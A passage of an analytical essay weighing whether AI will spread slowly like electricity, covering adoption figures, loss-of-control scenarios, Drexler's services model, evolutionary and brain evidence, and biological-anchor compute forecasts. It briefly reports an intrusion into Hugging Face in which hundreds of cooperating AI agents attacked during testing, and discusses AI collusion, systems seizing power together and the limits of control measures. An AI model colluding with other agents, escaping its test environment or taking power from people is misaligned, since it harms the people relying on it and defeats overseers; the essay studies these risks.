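The need to reorganise probably applies to AI too. If a lawyer drafts a filing in an hour instead of a day, the court still hears the case on the same date. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements.

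It is less certain that AI adoption will need decades of trial and error. Reis points out in *We're in 1905* that the 40-year lag was partly physical, since owners had to demolish multi-storey brick factories. Changing software and job descriptions is hard, but easier than that, and managers can now read about their predecessors' mistake. Many of the people who finally redesigned factories in the 1920s were newcomers who had never thought of the old layout as normal. An AI-based company needs far less capital to start than a factory did, so newcomers might arrive sooner this time.

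Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to fast delivery because, they argue, making a product available is different from getting people to use it. Their example is that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Later events partly undermine this example. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose. The software update had removed the obstacle without requiring users to learn anything.

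The most important difference between AI and electric motors is that a capable AI system might help redesign the workplace that adopts it. It might study a company's records, propose a new way of working, write the software for it and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems this causes are well known. An AI system could perhaps write the software for a replacement quickly, but regulators would still have to approve it and airports would have to switch over without closing. Such obstacles are a good reason to expect slow change in regulated industries, but a weaker one for software, advertising or finance.

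One precedent is also weak evidence for a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor add computers and the internet, whose effects likewise unfolded over decades. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) answers that the personal computer is the wrong comparison, because smartphones, search engines and social media spread within years. The predicted speed therefore depends largely on which technologies AI is compared with. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that even a slow change can be unlike any earlier one.

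### Adoption in 2026

Generative AI seems much more widely used by some measures than by others. One study found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%.

The longest official series on firms' use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau. The bureau first asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and later widened the question to any business function. The wider question also covers a shop that uses a chatbot for its advertising, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false jump in adoption. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the wider question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half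 a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years. If it follows the S-shaped curve common to new products, it will take about three and a half years.

That is much faster than electric drive, which in David's account took roughly two more decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half. But the Census question counts any use at all, and by a similar standard a factory with one electric lamp would have counted as using electricity in 1890.

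AI has gone furthest in software, but output there has risen much less than activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This can happen because coding is only part of the work of releasing a product. Suppose it is 36% of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster. The total work falls to 77% of what it was, so the same team can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56% unless the rest of the work changed too.

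Large firms show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect these results at an early stage if the electricity analogy holds, but we would expect much the same from a technology that was never going to be profitable.

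Revenue growth is evidence against slow adoption. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. It had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times). *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put Anthropic above that level by the end of July. Narayanan and Kapoor can dismiss user counts because many people try a chatbot once, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. Revenue growth is harder to explain this way, since customers who barely use a product seldom pay more for it each year.

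Even if every customer were American, the two companies' combined $105 billion would be only about 0.35% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. If that total tripled each year for three years, it would reach $2.8 trillion, about 9% of today's economy. No firm could justify spending that much while waiting decades for the benefits, so either growth will slow sharply within a few years or the analogy with electricity will fail.

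Some effects on employment have already appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A firm can stop hiring beginners without redesigning anything, which may be why this effect came early.

Both sides also interpret the same surveys differently. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such criticism by citing a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

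### What slow adoption changes about risk

If many organisations own many limited systems, a fault in one system is less likely to give it control over everything else. Slow adoption also lets people find faults in minor uses before they trust a system with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and object to putting a probability on it.

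Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can control AI without fully aligning it, by auditing systems, limiting their access and installing automatic cut-offs. In the guide, they write that this does not even seem particularly hard. Their confidence rests partly on a prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations are a poor test, since people often give willingly. The result therefore does not refute their prediction, but it makes the prediction less safe to rely on.

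The intrusion into Hugging Face is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of development matters less. The agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better isolation, which is ordinary security engineering, would have prevented the attack. But the developer has to have the safeguards ready before the tests begin, so the speed of development still matters.

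Slow diffusion gives even less protection from misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. It says safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders often have an advantage in computer security because they can examine their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. But many defenders are schools, hospitals and power companies, which are slow to adopt new technology. If criminals start using a new tool within weeks and hospitals take five years, slow diffusion increases the risk.

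For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, such as by helping hospitals with security and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They expect restrictions on AI models to gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones. They admit that American governments have done little to build resilience, which weakens the case for counting on it.

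### Loss of control without a dominant system

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that its holder can overcome all opposition. MTAIR describes three ways people could lose control of the future even if no AI system, company or state has such an advantage.

In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many misaligned systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Police forces might use systems that reduce recorded crime, and companies might use systems that raise reported customer satisfaction. The figures improve while actual safety and satisfaction decline, and each year fewer people understand the systems well enough to object. This leads to disaster only if the stand-ins diverge far enough from what people want and the economy has become too dependent on the systems for people to switch them off.

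A correlated automation failure also requires misaligned systems and dependence on them, but here the systems seek influence and together take power from people. Having many systems protects against this only if they fail independently. Suppose 100 services each have a 1% chance of a dangerous fault this year. If the faults are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one service fails, but almost no chance that most of them do. If all 100 run on the same underlying model and share its faults, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together, even if they come from different companies.

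MTAIR calls the remaining case "extreme Moloch", after an essay that used the god Moloch as a symbol of destructive competition. In this case, the systems have no technical fault and do what their owners want, but rival firms or states use them to compete so hard that they destroy most of what they value. Each rival might prefer to stop, but would lose to the others if it stopped alone. This could happen even if people did not depend on AI.

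Slow adoption helps most with the first two failures, because it delays dependence and leaves time to notice that the figures have become misleading. In MTAIR, dependence is more likely when AI speeds up economic growth and when firms have a strong incentive to remove people from decisions. Slow adoption reduces only the first of these pressures. People may also fail to notice dependence that grows by a few per cent a year until it is hard to reverse.

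Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern. They give more weight to inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust than to a machine takeover, though they doubt that these harms would end civilisation. MTAIR's model cannot settle that disagreement because it leaves out the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control. One would expect such a recovery if specialised systems spread slowly.

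### Whether services stay separate

The most common reply to Drexler is that companies will join services into agents because agents are useful. Suppose a project has 30 steps. A service completes each step in five minutes, and a person then spends half an hour checking the result and passing it on. The project takes 17.5 hours, including 15 hours of the person's time. An agent that handles the steps and handovers itself would take 2.5 hours. As services become faster, people account for a larger share of the time, and a company gains more by removing them from the process.

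Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling advantage over services and that competition gives firms little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the temptation to automate whole tasks will always exist, but they expect errors to discourage it. Recent evidence supports both points. McKinsey found that large firms are extending their use of agents, while OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that unreliable behaviour can delay a release.

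The leading systems are also less specialised than one might expect from CAIS, since the same model writes programs, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games. Drexler partly allows for this, because he thinks a system with broad knowledge can still perform a limited task. He also warned that services might make it easier to build dangerous agents, and he wanted more research on how agent-like behaviour might emerge from services.

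Drexler hopes that services can check one another, and argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Hundreds of agents did cooperate in the Hugging Face attack, but they ran on a few models from one company and faced the same kind of test, so conditions for cooperation were unusually good. Checks between systems of different design should work better, but a company that buys all its services from one developer will not have such checks.

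The companies that build AI have adopted agents faster than anyone else. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the September figures. AI companies don't face most of the usual barriers to adoption, because they need no regulator's approval to change how they write software and their staff know the tools well.

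This matters for the slow view because faster AI research could shorten the other steps too. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly, but they still expect limits outside the technology to prevent superintelligence. The handovers remain even inside the laboratories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

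## Do evolution and the brain show that intelligence is easy to build?

How far AI research can speed itself up depends on how hard each further gain in intelligence is, and evolution provides the longest record of such gains. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses an argument it traces to Hans Moravec and David Chalmers: natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same. The paper points out that this argument assumes evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, a premise that supporters tend to skip.

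People who expect rapid progress draw the stronger conclusion that the next small gain near human level is also easy. MTAIR found that this crux underlies many others. The fact that humans evolved cannot establish it alone, so the argument also needs evidence about how fast human intelligence rose and how the brain works.

### How quickly human intelligence rose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the fossil record suggests that intelligence was easy to improve. In the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, the human brain has become three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Brain sizes and tools suggest that intelligence rose at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, whereas progress should have slowed if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last.

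He supports this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with 5% less tissue, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour the smaller brain, leaving more energy for something else, such as the immune system. But brains grew, so better designs must have made additional tissue more valuable.

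One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in the human line, which could have allowed evolution to solve harder problems. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but he thinks population genetics limits how far this can explain the record. In a population of N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With 10,000 individuals and a 1% advantage, the chance is 2% and the spread takes about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to 460,000 years. Evolution would therefore have nearly stopped if the available improvements had become very small.

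This argument gives a lower bound on how much each mutation increased fitness, which may differ from how much it increased intelligence. If people competed for mates partly by being cleverer than their rivals, a tiny mental advantage could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky acknowledges this exception but doubts that it explains much.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting them for technology, science or accumulating culture, so he finds it unsurprising that they are bad at these things. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. AI developers reward useful reasoning throughout development, so Christiano expects it to appear much earlier and improve more smoothly than it did in our ancestors.

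In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, Ngo turned the disagreement into a thought experiment in which breeders always chose the monkeys that had made the most progress toward a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting a similar pattern. Ngo also asked whether 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating it. If it would, the improvements were available all along, but natural selection had not favoured them. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the case for a sudden jump more than the case that intelligence is easy to improve.

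Culture also makes the evolutionary record harder to interpret. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. Once people could pass on what they knew, their abilities could grow quickly with little change to the brain. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that evolution is a very bad reference class for AI training, because developers do not discard everything a network has learned each time they improve the training process. Much of the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer also comes from accumulated knowledge, so evolution improved the brain less than the gap suggests.

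### Why our own existence proves so little

Whether intelligent life arises on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who wonders how often it arises lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely that was.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. You were certain to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now about 99% likely.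 If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, and the two effects cancel to leave even odds.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce vastly more beings like us. The factor of 10^1000 would outweigh anything a biologist could discover, which some people see as a reason to reject the assumption. If we use only the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The useful evidence then comes from facts that could have been different even given that we exist.

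One such thing is intelligence outside our own ancestry. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use, and so did crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We could have existed without clever crows, so they are evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to complex learning is not extraordinarily hard.

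Two groups strengthened this evidence in 2025 by comparing the brains of birds, mammals and reptiles. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues found that the neurons in comparable sensory circuits of chicks and mice form at different times and in different places, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, while many excitatory types have diverged. Complex circuits seem to have evolved at least twice, partly from inherited components, which would make the layered cortex of mammals one of several workable designs.

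Shulman and Bostrom explain why convergent evolution cannot settle whether intelligence is easy to build. The common ancestor of intelligent species already had neurons, and may have had some other feature that evolution was very lucky to find. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor had. A crow's way of thinking may also be impossible to extend to science. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though our ancestors may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

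### Hard steps

Timing also provides evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. The time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to the lifetime of the Sun. If evolution typically needed far less time than the Sun allows, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it typically needs far more, and that Earth was one of the rare planets where intelligence appeared in time.

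In his model, evolution has to complete several hard steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to t^n. Evolution on Earth took about 4.4 billion of perhaps 5.5 billion available years, or 80%. Among planets that succeed, the share that finish at least this early is 0.8^n, which is 80% for one step, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Evolution on Earth could therefore have involved a few of these extremely improbable steps, but probably not hundreds.

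The model also implies that few of the lucky steps were recent. If there were seven and the last has just happened, the other six should be scattered evenly over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. This would be encouraging for engineers who could already build something like an ape's brain. But one lucky step, perhaps language, could still have happened in that period, and the model places no limit on how improbable it was.

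Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the whole model in a 2025 reassessment, arguing that the environment determined the timing of evolution. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, for example, and the air did not contain enough until late in Earth's history. Humans may have appeared about as soon as the planet could support them. If so, there is no coincidence to explain. Innovations may also seem unique only because other lineages that developed them died out, or because the first lineage crowded out the rest. If this is right, Carter's reason for thinking intelligence rare largely disappears. Intelligence might still be unlikely even once animals exist, but engineers would not face the same environmental delays.

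### A larger primate brain

If evolution produced human intelligence mainly by enlarging an existing brain design, that is more direct evidence than timing that intelligence is easy to increase. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei. She found that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Other animals' brains scale differently. Rodent neurons get larger as their number grows, so a rodent with a human's 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

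The total number of neurons does not predict intelligence well. An African elephant has about 257 billion, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead of elephants, but the long-finned pilot whale appears to have more than twice as many as we do. Whales' thinner cortex, sparser neurons and slower signals may explain why this doesn't make them more intelligent than us, but then intelligence depends on more than the number of neurons.

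Yudkowsky also doubts that size explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if size had been enough, the difference should have evolved in much less time. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, even though the gross anatomy is nearly the same. Both accounts imply fairly easy gains, but they favour different paths to HLMI. Herculano-Houzel's suggests that scaling up an existing design can produce large gains, while Yudkowsky's is compatible with Byrnes's expectation that a learning algorithm is still missing.

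### One algorithm or many

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, ask to what extent efficient algorithms for general intelligence can be derived from simple principles, as much of physics can. The main biological evidence comes from the cortex. According to the essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, some researchers think people are born with little more than a general learning system, a rough brain layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead think evolution supplied many specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and avoiding predators.

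The best-known evidence for a general learner comes from ferrets. In an experiment published in 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see, though less sharply than usual. Some blind people have learned to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process those echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex.

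On the other side, anatomists have known for a century that the cortex has distinct regions, which do the same jobs in the same places from person to person. This seems to favour built-in programs, but a general learner could produce the same pattern. If the nerves from the eyes always arrive at the back of the cortex, that area will always learn to see. The ferret experiment is more informative because it changed the input and kept the location the same. However, it compared two sensory areas, which have similar jobs, so it does not show that the same tissue could learn to plan or speak.

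Hanson's view that a mind consists of many separate tools could also explain the rewired ferrets. In *General Evolvable Brains*, he adds simple ways of searching for combinations of these tools. A brain with enough tools can do most tasks in many different ways, so it could cope when an injury or unusual input disables some of them.

### The size of the genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four chemicals and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and listing where each one leads would take about 450 million megabytes, some 600,000 times as much. The genome is too small to hold that list, so it must contain rules for growing a brain that then learns most of its details, much as a short training program can produce a network with billions of connection strengths. Yudkowsky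 takes this as a sign that the basic design is simple.

The argument rules out a design that needs 450 million megabytes of instructions, but the genome's 750 megabytes are not obviously simple. At 40 characters a line, they would fill nearly 19 million lines of code. The figure for the brain alone is lower, because much of the genome has nothing to do with it. The brain also needs cells to carry out the genome's instructions and an outside world to learn from, so some of the necessary complexity lies outside the genome.

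A short design can also be very hard to find. A random 30-letter password fits on one line, but nobody could guess it by trial and error. Evolution found the genome because many intermediate versions were useful. Whether engineers can also progress through useful intermediate versions depends on what they train their systems to do.

### The hard paths hypothesis

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo distinguishes two hypotheses about the environments in which AI systems learn. The easy paths hypothesis holds that many environments reward general intelligence and allow a system to reach it through small improvements. The hard paths hypothesis holds that such environments are rare. Even if a general mind might eventually do best in an environment, training may never find it, because at every stage some narrow trick brings a quicker reward.

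The history of AI gives this hypothesis some support. Researchers used to think that chess required general intelligence, but training on chess, Go or the strategy game StarCraft produced systems that could do little else. The selection effect makes it hard to refute the hypothesis with evidence from human evolution. Ngo lists many features of our ancestors' lives that may have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. If general intelligence required most of these together, designing an environment that produces it could be difficult.

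Ngo proposes another thought experiment in which every animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or energy use, and their brains evolve for 100 million years while their bodies stay the same. He expects most species to remain unable to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Solitary animals would gain little from language, and animals without hands would gain little from complex tools. His expectation is reasonable, but it is a guess, and even this experiment does not fully avoid the selection effect, because all these animals might share some ancient trait, such as competition for mates, that an artificial environment would lack.

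The hypothesis matters most for the path that would evolve HLMI in a computer. In MTAIR, this path needs enough hardware and an environment that selects for general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought the hardware for a direct replay of evolution would be far out of reach. The environment becomes much harder to build if a mind has to develop inside a body, because the simulated world must then be physically realistic. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning, with tests that gradually get harder, would probably work better than a copy of nature. Engineers could also avoid selecting for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. But a system might pass such tests with narrow skills, as chess programs did.

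Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* reported in 2019 on algorithms that explore many kinds of solution without aiming at a particular goal, since a solution that seems useless may turn out to be a stepping stone. One such system mastered two video games that popular machine-learning methods had failed at. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasted the usual "manual AI approach", in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one, with algorithms that would generate the whole machine. These algorithms would search for network designs, learning rules and training environments, and the search for environments is a direct attempt to overcome hard paths.

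Evolutionary methods have since become useful mainly in combination with language models. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program and an evolutionary procedure keeps the versions that score best. Evolving HLMI from scratch remains possible, but it is unlikely to be the first approach to succeed, because trained networks already do so much with less computation.

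### What trained networks add

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson dismissed the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture as "pure fantasy". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was far from human level, but Yudkowsky took the range of tasks it could do as evidence that one simple learning process can produce many skills.

GPT-3 also affected opinions about hard paths. In a reply to *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Rohin Shah wrote that GPT-3 had made him think designing a suitable environment might not be so hard, and that he now expected AGI sooner. Byrnes pointed out that evolution had faced a problem in producing language, because speaking and understanding are each of little use without the other. A network trained on text avoids this problem because it learns from language that already exists. Ngo agreed, but suspected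 that networks trained on text alone would stop improving before they developed real reasoning.

He may have been right about text alone, since developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But the resulting systems have solved very difficult mathematics and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which would be surprising if useful environments were extremely rare. A limited form of the hypothesis is now more plausible, because good environments exist for mathematics and programming but nobody has an equally good one for running an organisation.

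These results bear more directly on HLMI than evidence from ferrets or fossils does, because they come from the kind of system that may become HLMI. But they are weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to create from nothing. Human text contains the results of biological evolution and thousands of years of culture, and a network can learn from it without repeating either, just as a student can learn calculus in a year without having to invent it.

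"Easy" is also ambiguous here, since the scaling laws show that gains can be easy to find but expensive. Biology offers little evidence about whether gains stay easy above human level, because no animal has gone further. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above that level, and brains may have stopped growing because large heads make birth dangerous. These points make a sharp rise at exactly our level unlikely, but they don't show how the difficulty changes further up.

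### How the answer changes the risk

MTAIR combines the analogies by weighting each finding by how much more likely it would be if marginal intelligence improvements were easy. Suppose someone starts at even odds and considers three findings: the scaled-up primate brain, the adaptable cortex and the small genome. If each is twice as likely when improvements are easy, and all are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But all three might follow from the cortex growing by repeating much the same tissue. They should then count only once, which gives 67%. MTAIR's method assumes independence, so it can overstate the strength of overlapping evidence.

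Suppose the same person thinks developers have a 40% chance of running out of time to correct a misaligned system if gains are easy, and a 10% chance if they are hard. The overall chance is 25% if easy and hard gains are equally likely, 30% if the person counts the biological findings once, and 37% if the person counts them three times.

Whether the hard paths hypothesis is true affects how much warning there would be before AI reaches general intelligence. If developers have to build a separate environment for each kind of work, outsiders can see which abilities they are training and prepare for them. If a single environment would produce general intelligence, there might be almost no warning. One commenter on Ngo's post therefore urged anyone who knew how to design such an environment not to share it, since the knowledge would help AI developers more than safety researchers. Ngo agreed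 that some specific tricks were better left unpublished, but thought secrecy needed a strong justification, because safety research depends on good ideas even more than AI development does.

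## How analogies are turned into dates

People also use facts about the brain and evolution to forecast when HLMI will arrive. They estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, called a biological anchor, and then work out when a developer could afford that much. Another method treats HLMI as one more ambitious project or economic revolution, with a forecast based on how often such projects have succeeded or such revolutions have occurred in a given year. The two methods give very different answers for the next ten years, mainly because only the first uses evidence about how fast AI is advancing.

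### The brain's speed and the lifetime anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could first afford to train a transformative model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. MTAIR reused her anchors, with small changes, for HLMI, which is a slightly different milestone.

Most of the anchors start from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of making this estimate and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance. Counting the signals between neurons gives a similar figure. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each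 passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If each signal is worth one operation, 10^15 FLOP per second is near the top of the range, but it is too low if each is worth many.

Earlier estimates differ by more. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the retina in 1988 and got 10^13, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2 × 10^16 in 2001. Carlsmith's figure is a reasonable middle value, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It estimates the compute needed to run a mind once someone has the right program, and is little help in estimating how hard that program is to find.

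The lifetime anchor assumes that training a machine takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10^15 FLOP per second, 18 years (5.7 × 10^8 seconds) comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Published estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 35 times as much, and GPT-4 still fell short of doing nearly all human information-processing work. The raw anchor was therefore too low as a threshold for the training methods of that time.

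It may still be right about what is possible, since children do learn with that much computation. Either GPT-4's training used computation much less efficiently than a brain does, or evolution had done part of the child's learning in advance. Byrnes prefers the first explanation, so he expects a better algorithm to need only about 10^22 FLOP.

Cotra did not rely on the raw figure either. She estimated 32 years of brain activity at 10^24 FLOP, then raised the median a thousandfold to 10^27, partly because AI systems learn slowly. A human would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Another reason was that AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train. If a run of that size or slightly larger could transform the world, some company would probably have paid for one already. Ruling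 out the smallest values for this reason raised the median to 10^28, and Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the total weight. GPT-4 used about a five-hundredth of 10^28 FLOP, so its limitations refute the raw anchor but not her adjusted version.

### The other anchors

The neural-network anchors estimate how much training a network of roughly the brain's power would need if it resembled present ones. Cotra assumed that it would perform 10^16 operations per subjective second, ten times the brain's speed, to allow for cruder design. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A typical network of that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and larger networks need more training examples. The calculation is then

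training compute = operations per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

The length of an example is the hardest part to estimate. Cotra called it the effective horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This may take about a second for a model that predicts the next word and a year for one that runs a company. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. For the medium horizon, 8.8 hours is about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds and her median implies roughly 10^14 examples, so the total is 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

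The genome anchor keeps the same speed and a long horizon but gives the model only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model and noted that if they could, AI systems should already have been better at learning new games.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

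| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so the weights matter a great deal. Cotra set them by judgement, while MTAIR tries to derive them from cruxes. Its model gives more weight to the lower anchors the easier marginal intelligence improvements are, and a person who takes the small genome as a sign of a simple brain design gives more weight to the genome anchor. MTAIR also adjusts the evolution anchor upward, in case evolution was lucky at some hard step, and downward, because engineers could use smaller populations and clearer tests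 than nature did.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the largest figure with a different method. They converted the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the rate the human body achieves, which gave an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's median. If the compute available to developers grows tenfold a year, this factor of five changes the date by only about eight months.

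### From compute to a date

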